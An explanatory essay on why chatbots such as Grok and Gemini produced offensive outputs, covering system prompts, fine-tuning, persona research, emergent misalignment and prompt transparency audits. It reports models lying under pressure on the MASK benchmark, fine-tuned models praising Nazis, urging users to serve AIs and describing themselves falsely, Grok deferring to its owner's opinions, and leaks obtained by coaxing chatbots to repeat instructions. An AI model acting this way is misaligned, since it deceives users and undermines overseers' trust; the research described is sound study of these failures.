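Knowing history is an ability, and exams measure it by counting correct answers. Grok would lose marks on such an exam for casting doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and Gemini would lose marks for drawing Nazi-era German soldiers as Black men and Asian women. On this view, step 2 is false for the outputs that made the episodes famous.

A model can keep an ability without using it. If the weights are fixed, a model's capability is at least as high as its best score under any instructions that don't reveal the answers. A new system prompt can lower the score users see, but the company can get the old score back by restoring the old prompt. Grok's verdict on "white genocide" returned to what it had been in much the same way the day after the May edit.

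*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar distinction. Each item concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, and several others ask about it neutrally. The test treats consistent neutral answers as the model's belief. A false belief counts as inaccuracy, and a statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. Highly capable models tended to be accurate on more than 70 per cent of items, but no model was clearly honest on more than 46 per cent. Grok 2 lied on 63 per cent. A model that gives the right figure when asked neutrally but a wrong one under pressure evidently still has the knowledge.

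xAI found that Grok 4 lied less often on the same benchmark when its system prompt included an instruction to be honest. The card gives a rate of 43 per cent, apparently with the instruction in place, but no figure without it, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

#### Playing a kindergartener

In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) gave three small reasoning models 1,568 exam questions, from elementary school to A-level, and told them to answer in six roles ranging from kindergartener to university teacher. The models adopted the voice of each role, but their accuracy hardly changed. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, scored 91.6 per cent with no role and averaged 91.5 per cent across the six roles. It still answered 90 per cent of the questions that were too advanced for its role correctly.

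The researchers then told the models to reply "idk" to anything beyond the role's level. Qwen's accuracy fell to 43 per cent on the advanced questions but stayed at about 92 per cent on questions within the role. Its weights were the same, so it could still solve the questions it now got wrong or declined. The instruction had almost no effect on OLMo-3-7B, which scored 80 per cent on the advanced questions. Its score fell to 25 per cent only when the researchers also wrote the opening of its answer, and that nearly halved its accuracy on the easier questions too.

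Accuracy can also fall unintentionally. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that telling models to act as experts lowered their average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 71.6 to 68.0 per cent with a short description of the expert and to 66.3 with a long one. Mistral-7B correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least three with two dice as 35/36, but miscounted the outcomes when told to act as a mathematician. The researchers suspect that the persona makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. A safety-monitor persona, however, raised the refusal rate on one set of attacks from 53 to 71 per cent.

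Other studies find smaller or inconsistent effects. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), 38 expert roles made answers seem more expert and better structured but less readable, with little difference in overall quality. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested ten personas on each of several models. GPT-OSS 120B's score changed by 0.3 points, Llama 3.3 70B's got worse, and Llama 3.1 8B's improved by 10.4 points. The personas contained no facts about Igbo culture, so Llama 3.1 8B must already have contained more knowledge of it than its original score indicated.

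A description of the user can also affect accuracy. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that telling a model about a user with no connection to the subject could reduce its accuracy on biomedical research questions by up to 55 per cent of the original level.

These results answer the objection in cases where only the prompt or the context changed. They also mean that a benchmark score is a lower bound on capability, and sometimes well below it. "Capability" could instead mean the score of the product as the company has set it up, since that is all its users get. Step 2 would then fail for Grok, but this would do little to help the objection, because capability would then change with the company's instructions, and its trend would be an even poorer guide to what a chatbot will say.

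### When tuning costs ability

Fine-tuning is less certain than new instructions to leave capability unchanged, because it can overwrite what a model has learned. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models on 1,617 conversations rewritten in a warmer tone. Across tests of facts, medicine and resistance to disinformation, the chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. Scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They concluded that the models had kept their general abilities and that the warmth had made them less reliable. Two models fine-tuned on a cold version of the same conversations did about as well as the originals or better. Warm system prompts also made models less reliable,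 but the effect was weaker and less consistent.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three models on 15,870 conversations of the same kind, including a version with the tone unchanged. Training on that version lowered scores at least as much as training on the warm one. A DeepSeek model fell from 82 to 55 per cent on GSM8K and from 49 to 35 on a trivia test. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 39 to 25 on GSM8K, though Qwen3-8B held steady on that test. The team attributes the losses to the mismatch between casual conversations and exam questions. When it trained on about 4,800 examples that resembled the tests, most of the losses on mathematics and trivia disappeared, even with warm answers.

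The two findings are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, and at least two of their models were small, whereas the cold versions that stayed capable in the earlier study had 32 and 70 billion weights. Light fine-tuning may well change a large model without harming its abilities, while heavy fine-tuning damages those of a small one.

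Even the larger drops in score may not be entirely due to lost ability. Shi and colleagues also tried warm system prompts without any fine-tuning, and one of them raised Llama's GSM8K score from 39 to 65 per cent, perhaps because its detailed instructions led the model to set out its reasoning. The same prompt lowered Llama's score on medical reasoning from 43 to 22 per cent. If the original 39 was so far below what Llama could do, a better prompt might partly reverse the fall to 25 after fine-tuning. To show that fine-tuning has removed an ability, testers first have to try several prompts on the tuned model.

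Whether Gemini's capability stayed the same depends largely on which model Google tuned. If Solana's sources are right that Google trained a small model to rewrite requests, Imagen 2's weights did not change, and it could draw a German soldier of 1943 as well as before. If Google fine-tuned Imagen 2 itself on more varied pictures, it may have lost some of that ability. The experiments with DALL-E 3 make fine-tuning less likely to be the main cause of Gemini's errors, since adding words to requests was enough to produce similar errors.

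## Why a small change can have wide effects

An instruction with no condition can explain Grok's replies about South Africa, but not its July replies. xAI blamed the July replies on instructions about tone, candour and keeping people interested, so what the model had already learned probably explains why those instructions led to praise of Hitler.

### Characters learned from text

In pre-training, a model learns to predict how a text continues, and much of that text is by or about people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. A good continuation depends on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. A model that can continue stories, speeches and forum arguments can therefore produce many characters. On this account, fine-tuning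 refines one of them, the Assistant, and a chatbot's users are reading what that character says. Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, don't claim the idea is original.

Traits are linked in a model because they occur together in its training text. A reader who learns that a fictional plumber has deliberately left a gas joint loose will not be surprised when he later cheats at cards. Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then said that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century.

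The reasoning follows Bayes' rule, under which the probability of each explanation after an observation is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by how likely the observation would be if that explanation were true. In this invented example, the training data shows the Assistant putting a security hole into a user's code without being asked.

| Character | Probability at first | Chance of writing the hole | After one example | After two examples |
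|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful professional | 95% | 1% | 37% | 2% |
| Sarcastic joker | 3% | 20% | 24% | 19% |
| Malicious expert | 2% | 50% | 39% | 79% |

Real training makes small adjustments over thousands of examples, and nobody has found a table like this inside a model. But the example shows why the user's request matters. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, all three characters would be about equally likely to write it, and the probabilities would hardly change.

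### Goedecke's bet about July

Goedecke applied this account to both Grok and Gemini in July 2025, apparently before xAI had explained the replies. He describes a "personality space" containing the many characters in the training text. Fine-tuning selects part of that space, and the system prompt narrows it further to a single recognisable character, such as Claude or Grok. Developers have little control over which traits are close together in this space, so a company that trains its model to be slightly more right-wing may push it "all the way to Mecha-Hitler".

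He thought the July replies probably came mainly from training on human ratings, because they seemed too extreme for a system prompt to produce, though he also suspected a prompt change. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing of New York University also thinks a shift in training is a more likely cause than a prompt. The American Prospect (2025) reported that experts suspected fine-tuning, a new system prompt or both.

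xAI's ablations then pointed to the instructions, and Musk blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer. If they are right, Goedecke lost the main part of his bet. He had also guessed that the prompt itself contained something like "Mecha-Hitler", since the word was so specific. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video about the episode, traces it to a video-game reference that a user made in a thread. Goedecke seems to have underestimated how far a few instructions and a hostile thread can move a model between them.

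Losing the bet does not refute his theory, because he had already said that the system prompt helps choose the character. If fine-tuning leaves unpleasant characters in the weights, a prompt may be able to bring one out. Messing's point also still partly applies. He compared a company relying on one system prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric to attaching a plane's wings with duct tape, and xAI's explanation does not cover why Grok's training did so little to prevent it.

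Goedecke's explanation of Gemini is less convincing. He thinks that Google's efforts against racial bias pushed the model into a strange part of personality space, where it drew Black Nazis. But if software rewrote the requests, the image model drew what the rewritten requests specified, and its personality isn't needed to explain the pictures. His explanation fits Gemini's lectures about stereotypes better. A chatbot trained to be careful about one kind of picture could plausibly have started scolding users in general, though nobody outside Google has been able to test that.

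### Training on bad code and bad advice

The best-known evidence for bundled traits comes from Betley and colleagues. In 2025 they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The model's behaviour also changed on subjects far from programming. According to Goedecke's summary, it gave deceptive advice, suggested that users become slaves of AIs and praised Nazis. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. In AI research, "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from a system.

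*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither of the two controls, training on secure code and training on insecure code presented as educational, had the effect. The educational control is more informative because the code was just as insecure, but writing it no longer implied a bad character.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned each model on one set, then gave it 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour. A grading model checked the responses for malicious intent to harm or control people, or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts.

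Models became misaligned after training on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not after training on the matching correct sets. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting. When good and bad examples were mixed, a quarter bad data was enough to cause misalignment with health advice, whereas code took about three-quarters.

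A model might become broadly misaligned by copying the style of the wrong answers it was trained on, which another model had written under instructions to be wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score. Rewarding wrong answers still caused broad misalignment. In their written reasoning, some models mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy" persona, where the original model had referred to its role as ChatGPT.

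#### Finding the character inside the model

Wang and colleagues then looked for the character in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks that activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise. One responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in the badly trained models made them behave better. Because changing the feature changed the behaviour, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation that the feature affects how the model behaves.

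*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The team trained each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight open questions, thirty times each. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4 per cent for models trained on good advice in the same subjects. Amplifying one feature in an aligned Gemma model raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62 per cent. Amplifying randomly chosen features had almost no effect, but only about a fifth of the features the team had picked as promising worked.

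Even the worst of the fine-tuned models gave ordinary answers most of the time, so inconsistent behaviour doesn't prove that the cause is superficial, such as a prompt, rather than a change to the weights. This matters for Grok, which 80,000 Hours describes as praising Hitler when baited, then calling him a genocidal monster in a follow-up.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features and found stories about villains and domination, as the account predicts. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. This may be because an answer written in the Assistant's place gives much more information about the Assistant than a story about a tyrant does. The phrasing of model-written text could also be responsible, and the experiment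 doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Where the account runs into trouble

The same data can have different effects depending on how a developer trains on it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that small adapters trained on insecure code moved Qwen2.5 models towards the harmful persona, but that full fine-tuning on the same data moved them away from it. According to the paper, strengthening an existing persona is the easiest way to fit the insecure code when training can adjust only a few numbers, but a model that can adjust all its weights can learn to write insecure code as a separate habit.

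If so, blocking that shortcut should reduce broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes removing the persona's direction from a model's internal activity throughout training with a small adapter. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4 per cent. The model still learned the coding skill, so the skill could be separated from the persona that usually came with it.

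Ordinary data also dilutes the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on an equal mix of bad advice and general chat, and only one became significantly misaligned, at 18 per cent. Companies usually fine-tune on varied data, so laboratory results from training only on bad examples probably overstate the danger of a few bad examples.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues provide a good test of this with a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It had little safety training to erode, but fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version. Erosion can't easily explain this result, though it may still contribute in other models.

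The harmful character may also not be a single, coherent one. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each resulting model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one. Models trained on risky financial, sports or medical advice chose the misaligned description at least 96 per cent of the time. Those trained on insecure code, or on bad security or legal advice, chose the aligned one every time. Yet when the legal model was asked 350 questions ten times each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 92 per cent of them. A malicious character might lie about itself, but if that counts as an explanation, almost any self-description would fit the theory of a single harmful character. Weckauff and colleagues found signs that the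 models represent harmful behaviour and self-assessment separately, which suggests that training can change one without changing the other.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises another possibility, that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. It proposes preserving that ability during training and checking whether the Assistant still turns harmful. If it does, the model's switch to a different character is enough to explain the change.

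### Prompts and training change the same traits

Most of this evidence concerns fine-tuning, whereas xAI blamed instructions. Anthropic's 2025 work on *persona vectors*, by Chen and colleagues, connects the two. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to find one from a description of the trait, by taking the difference between average activity in two contrasting groups:

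persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Adding a multiple of the vector while the model is running strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Marks and colleagues report that training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation can all move a model along the same vectors. This supports the idea that a prompt can draw out a character that training could also have made permanent. They caution that the features researchers can interpret may disproportionately be ones the model carried over from pre-training, which would make the evidence look more favourable than it is.

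A conversation can also shift the character without any such instruction. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction with the default Assistant at one end, and finds that both deliberate prompting and some natural conversations can move a model away from that end. On 8 July Grok had instructions to reply like a human, and users in many threads were trying to provoke it. Both could have moved it away from the default Assistant.

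### How far instructions reach into a model

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured which kinds of instruction change a model's processing most. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a row of numbers for every token. Usama and Chang gave 17 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, the same 100 questions without a system prompt and under each of 20 short prompts. They compared the layers using a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

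CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here X is the table of a layer's numbers in one condition and Y is the table in the other, both with each column's average subtracted. The T means swapping a table's rows and columns, and double bars around a table mean the square root of the sum of its squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens have the same relations to one another in both tables. For instance, doubling every number in Y leaves the score unchanged because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by four.

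A layer counted as altered if its average score fell below 0.95. For the 14 smaller models, comparisons under identical prompts averaged 0.997, so ordinary noise rarely comes close to that threshold.

| Kind of instruction | Share of layers altered |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format of the answer | 44.5% |
| Restriction to a subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
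| Minimal | 4.9% |

The gap between persona prompts and safety prompts was at least as clear in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, at 81.5 and 9.1 per cent respectively. Prompt length doesn't explain the gap, since the safety prompts were slightly longer on average. Personas further from a chatbot's usual manner tended to alter more layers. The Shakespearean actor altered 61 per cent of them, and the kindergarten teacher altered 36 per cent.

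A simple classifier could usually identify from any layer which category of prompt was in force, so the safety instructions did reach the models, but they didn't reorganise much of the processing. Usama and Chang conclude that safety prompts are shallow and therefore easy to get round. A shallow change can still have a large effect, though. As they note, refusing a request may require only a small adjustment near the output, and the difference between a refusal and an answer is large for the user.

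The claim that restrictive and permissive instructions use "identical computational pathways" is too strong. The prompt "You have no restrictions" altered the layers in almost the same pattern as the safety prompts, with a correlation of 0.997. But CKA measures how much a layer has changed, not in which direction, so two instructions with opposite effects could produce the same pattern.

Usama and Chang tested whether the altered layers affected the output by replacing the activity in the five most altered layers with activity from a run without the prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the output more than doing the same to the five least altered layers. The test used ten coding requests and measured how much of each answer looked like code, so it is better evidence about format than about persona or safety.

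With those limits, the results suggest how lines about manner could have overcome Grok's "core values". The lines xAI blamed were instructions about what kind of speaker to be and how to write replies, so they are most like the persona and format prompts. A rule against hateful content would be closer to the safety prompts. However, nobody has published the same measurements for Grok, and a model can follow a safety instruction well without reorganising half its layers.

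### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Grok 4's behaviour is harder to explain, because no published instruction called for it. Two days after the model's release, Willison (2025), in *Grok*, described asking it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. In its visible reasoning, it wrote that Grok had no personal opinions and that searching might help with a controversial topic. It then searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts, and answered "Israel". In another user's run, it looked for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

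The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion and immigration, but not when they asked about the best type of mango. The system prompt that Grok repeated to Willison did not mention Musk. It told Grok to look for sources representing all sides if a controversial question needed a search.

Willison's explanation starts with the prompt, which identifies the model as Grok 4, built by xAI. The model had presumably learned in training that Musk owned xAI. A system that describes itself as having no opinions has no obvious answer to a question about what "you" think, so its reasoning turned to the owner's opinions instead. When the question was changed from "who do you support" to "who should one support", the model ran five searches and produced a long table of arguments from both sides. A few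 runs can't confirm Willison's explanation, but xAI gave essentially the same one on 15 July. The reasoning Willison saw differed slightly, because it justified the search by Musk's influence and didn't mention that he owned the company.

The theory of learned characters can explain this behaviour, since an employee who checks the owner's opinion before speaking is a familiar figure. It could have explained the opposite just as easily, with Grok as the independent-minded employee, so the case is a poor test of the theory. The case does show that the effect of a plain statement of identity depends on what other information the model has. Deliberate training could also have played a part. On 13 July xAI wrote in a comment in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", which suggests that the company did not blame the instructions alone.

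#### A surname from a meme

Grok has no surname, so when users asked what its surname was, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025) reports that Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, answered "Hitler".

In this feedback loop, Grok's replies on 8 July led to jokes and news coverage, which a newer model found through web search and took as information about itself. By then, xAI had already deleted the old instructions. Goedecke had warned that a model searching for Grok would read that it was a Nazi "and may act accordingly". He also expected the coverage to enter later training data, where deleting a prompt would have no effect on it. 80,000 Hours suggests that a faster version of the loop may have operated on 8 July itself, if Grok was searching live posts on X as it wrote. That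 is plausible, but xAI has not explained how the bot worked in enough detail to confirm it.

xAI's repair was another instruction. It told Grok to base its responses on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". A separate instruction for questions about Grok's identity told it not to trust outside sources and to avoid searching, and xAI later added "even when asked", as Willison records. This breaks the loop by keeping the web out of the context. It also means that Grok can't look up a true report about itself, even for a user who wants one.

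### Prompting and fine-tuning compared

| | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Takes effect at once | Needs a training run and a release |
| Cost | Little more than the time to write it | Training data, computing time and new tests |
| Breadth | Potentially every conversation in one product | Potentially every product that uses the new weights |
| Reversal | Delete the line | Restore the old weights or train again |
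| Visibility to outsiders | Readable if the company publishes it or the chatbot repeats it | Changed answers only, unless the weights are public |

80,000 Hours calls prompt edits "the shallowest possible fix" and argues that xAI got into the habit of making them because the alternatives take more time and money. The extra training can be small, though. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the broad misalignment from a model trained on insecure code with just 120 examples of secure code. Testing and release account for much of the remaining difference, and a developer who skips the tests to save time on a prompt edit learns about side effects from users.

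Deleting a line from the instructions is also easier than retraining the model, but the posts that the line produced remain, as the surname shows. Retraining can also leave part of a problem in place. When Wang and colleagues used correct health advice to repair their insecure-code model, broad misalignment fell to 0.5 per cent, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code than one repaired with secure code. A company that tested only for hostile answers would not have found the insecure code.

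Developers who can examine a model's internal activity may notice a bad change before it affects the answers. In OpenAI's experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad. The model still scored zero for misalignment at that point, so a customer testing it through its answers would have found nothing wrong.

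## Who can change the instructions, and how outsiders can tell

Outsiders usually have to rely on a model's answers, any instructions the company has published, and the company's account of what went wrong, because they can't examine the model's internal activity. xAI blamed an employee in February 2025, an unnamed person in May and a code update in July, and each explanation implies something different about what the company intended.

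### Approved, unapproved and accidental changes

A change to a chatbot's instructions or tuning is *approved* if someone with the authority to make it did so on purpose, *unapproved* if someone made it on purpose without that authority, and *accidental* if nobody meant to make it. These terms describe the change itself, so an approved change can still have unintended effects. Google approved the tuning that varied the people in Gemini's pictures, but apparently did not intend the pictures of Black Nazis.

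| Change | Kind, on the company's account | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's tuning to show a range of people, 2024 | Approved | None about the approval, though staff may have known of the fault before launch |
| Grok's line on sources critical of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Unapproved | The employee needed nobody's confirmation to make the edit |
| Grok's instruction about South Africa, May 2025 | Unapproved | xAI has neither named the person nor published the text |
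| Grok's line on "politically incorrect" claims, July 2025 | Approved | None, since xAI published the line and later restored a version of it |
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | Accidental | They closely resemble xAI's policy at the time |

A chatbot's answers can't show how its instructions came to be changed. Suppose its prompt tells it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. An executive might have approved that line, an employee might have added it without permission, or a code update might have restored it from an old file. The model receives the same words in all three cases, so its replies are equally likely to be offensive. Only the company's records can show who made the change and whether anyone approved it.

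How a company can prevent a repeat depends on the kind of change. Requiring a second person to review every edit makes it harder for a rogue employee to add a line. Review is little help against a bad instruction that all of management likes, and it can miss accidents, because the person submitting the edit doesn't know there is a problem to point out.

### The promises of May 2025

xAI was fairly open about its prompts even before the replies about South Africa. In a post about the February edit, since deleted, Babuschkin wrote that the company did not protect its system prompts because users should be able to see what it was asking Grok to do, as Willison records.

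In May, xAI promised to publish the prompts on GitHub for public comment, review every edit, and monitor around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI already had a review process, so the promise to review every edit was a promise to enforce an existing rule.

Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler. The lines xAI blamed were not in the published prompt, so outsiders who read it had no warning. The files xAI publishes on GitHub are templates, and the model receives a template combined with any text the code adds. xAI said that code in the July update had appended the old instructions, so the template on GitHub could have been accurate and still lacked them.

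Willison pointed out that xAI was updating the collection by hand and suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. That would fix delays and forgotten edits, but the automatic copy would have to come from the text the model receives to catch a case like July's.

A review of prompt edits would probably have missed the update too. A reviewer watching the prompt file would have seen no change, and a reviewer of the code might not have looked at the old text it was adding. xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the update. A better check would be to run the new code, read the complete instructions it produces, and test them on some hostile threads before release, as xAI did only after the episode.

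The round-the-clock team is harder to judge because, although a little over 16 hours passed between the update and the shutdown of Grok's replies on X, the worst replies may have come late in that period. But Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, and even a simple search for repeated phrases should have caught that. This kind of monitoring can shorten an episode, but it works only after somebody has read the bad replies.

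xAI did keep the promise to publish in other cases. When it told Grok 4 in mid-July not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs, Willison could link to the exact edit on GitHub.

### What the companies disclose now

xAI still hosts its prompts, but they are old. On GitHub, SpaceXAI lists 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to the collection. It updated other projects on the same page as late as 10 September 2026, so the company had not simply stopped using the site. Grok 4.7 was in use by October 2026. It could in theory still run on a prompt from the previous November, but that would be surprising for a company that revised its prompt several times in one week of July 2025.

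In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its user-facing chat products. xAI has released at least one newer prompt, in the public code for its coding tool, Grok Build. But that prompt doesn't show what instructions the bot on X has been given about politics.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared eight companies in November 2025. Its *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that the collection xAI had published included prompts for its chatbot, for the bot on X, and for a feature that explains posts, along with text that xAI inserted ahead of requests sent through the API. The roughly 1,240 unseen tokens that Convovo found in 2026 may be a later version of that inserted text, but outsiders can't check because xAI has not kept the collection current.

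The institute credited xAI with releasing the "full text" of its prompts, but that description is too generous after July. It found that Anthropic also published prompts, while Google, OpenAI, Meta and three Chinese developers disclosed none for their leading systems. A European code of practice asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but they can do so without publishing it.

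After the Gemini episode, Google made promises about testing before launch. The evidence that it kept them is its own announcement when it brought back images of people. To check this, an outsider would need the test requests, how often the resulting pictures showed too little variety among people, and how often they showed too much.

Publishing Gemini's system prompt might not have exposed the fault. If Solana's sources are right, the rule was in the weights of the small model that rewrote image requests. It would have been more useful to publish the diversity policy behind that model's training examples or, better still, some of the rewritten requests.

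### What a published prompt can leave out

Patsakis and colleagues collected 407 system prompts from 62 companies in June and July 2026, using four public collections. Anthropic had published 31 of the prompts itself. The rest were leaked or reconstructed texts, which people often obtain by persuading a chatbot to repeat its instructions. For five Claude models, the team could compare a published version with a leaked one.

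The last column below gives the share of the published version's five-word sequences that also occur, word for word, in the leaked one.

| Model | Words in published prompt | Words in leaked prompt | Published text found in leaked prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
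| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Average | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

Most of the extra text is about tools, such as how to run a search or edit a file. Tool instructions made up 17 per cent of the average published prompt and 57 per cent of the average leaked one, while safety policy made up 34.5 and 8.9 per cent respectively. Patsakis and colleagues call this an inversion, and someone who reads only the published prompts will overestimate the share of Claude's instructions that concerns safety. But the leaked prompts are so much longer that they contain more safety text, roughly 1,800 words compared with 1,060. Anthropic seems to have left out much of the tool documentation rather than published a misleadingly strict set of rules.

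These shares are approximate because a simple program sorted the paragraphs by their vocabulary. In a check of 48 paragraphs, it sorted 35 correctly, including four of the six about tools and four of the six about safety.

A published prompt is therefore good evidence that the company gave the model those instructions, but poor evidence that it gave no others. The length of the missing text is also a weak guide to its importance. Seventeen thousand words on tools may hardly affect a chatbot's opinions, whereas the July list that xAI blamed would fit on an index card. The sixfold difference may not hold for Grok or Gemini, since all five pairs come from Anthropic.

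The leaked texts may be incomplete, altered or partly invented, and 341 of the 407 files have no near-copy in another collection to compare them with. A high overlap with the published prompt is evidence that the shared passages are real, but not that the rest is, because anyone making up a leak could start by pasting in the official text. The low overlap for Sonnet 4.6 might mean that the leaked and published versions date from different weeks, or that the leak is a bad copy.

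Leaked prompts are an even worse record of changes. Successive official prompts for Claude's Sonnet models differed by an average of 1,319 added or removed words, compared with 15,049 in a chain of leaked Claude prompts from a similar period. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the difference to unstable leaks rather than to heavy rewriting by Anthropic.

### Detecting a change from the answers alone

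Outsiders who can't read a chatbot's system prompt can still check whether its answers have changed by more than chance. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) adapted a test that Levin and colleagues had designed to detect whether someone had copied a company's system prompt.

1. Write a few open questions on the subject of interest. For Grok, one asked whether schools should focus more on national pride or on acknowledging past injustices.
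2. Ask each question several times and keep the answers. Do the same again at a later date.
3. Use a language model to turn every answer into a long row of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar rows.
4. Average the rows from the earlier date to get *a*, average those from the later date to get *b*, and calculate how similar the two averages are.
5. For each question, mix the earlier and later answers together, split them at random into two batches of the original size, and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
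6. Count how often a random split gives a similarity as low as the real one, or lower. If that happens in fewer than 5 per cent of the splits, report a change.

The measure of similarity in the fourth step is the cosine of the angle between the two averages:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two rows and adding the results, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in *a*. The similarity is 1 if the averages point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows.

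The random splits show how different two batches can look when the date makes no difference. Suppose a chatbot has only two answers to a question, one cautious and one partisan. An auditor asks four times in June and gets the cautious answer each time, then asks four times in July and gets the partisan one each time. Only two of the 70 ways to divide eight answers into two batches of four separate them this cleanly. If the date made no difference, the probability of this result would therefore be 2/70, or about 3 per cent, so the auditor reports a change. If one of the July answers had been cautious, 10 of the 70 divisions, or about 14 per cent, would have been at least as lopsided, and four repetitions would not have been enough to report a change.

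Kröger and Barkett first tried short invented prompts on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Some instructed the model to adopt a religion, and others instructed it to let sympathy for a conspiracy theory influence its answers without mentioning the theory. At least about a quarter of the comparisons were controls, in which the prompt stayed the same. The test gave the right verdict at least 95 per cent of the time.

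They then took the prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4 and wrote a version with a conservative Christian slant. The test detected the change in all 37 comparisons between the two versions and raised no false alarms in 13 controls. This is encouraging, but all 37 detections involve the same heavily rewritten prompt, which had a new instruction to favour traditional values and similar phrases added to four other instructions. There were also too few controls to show much about false alarms, because a test that wrongly reports a change 5 per cent of the time would make no errors in 13 controls about half the time.

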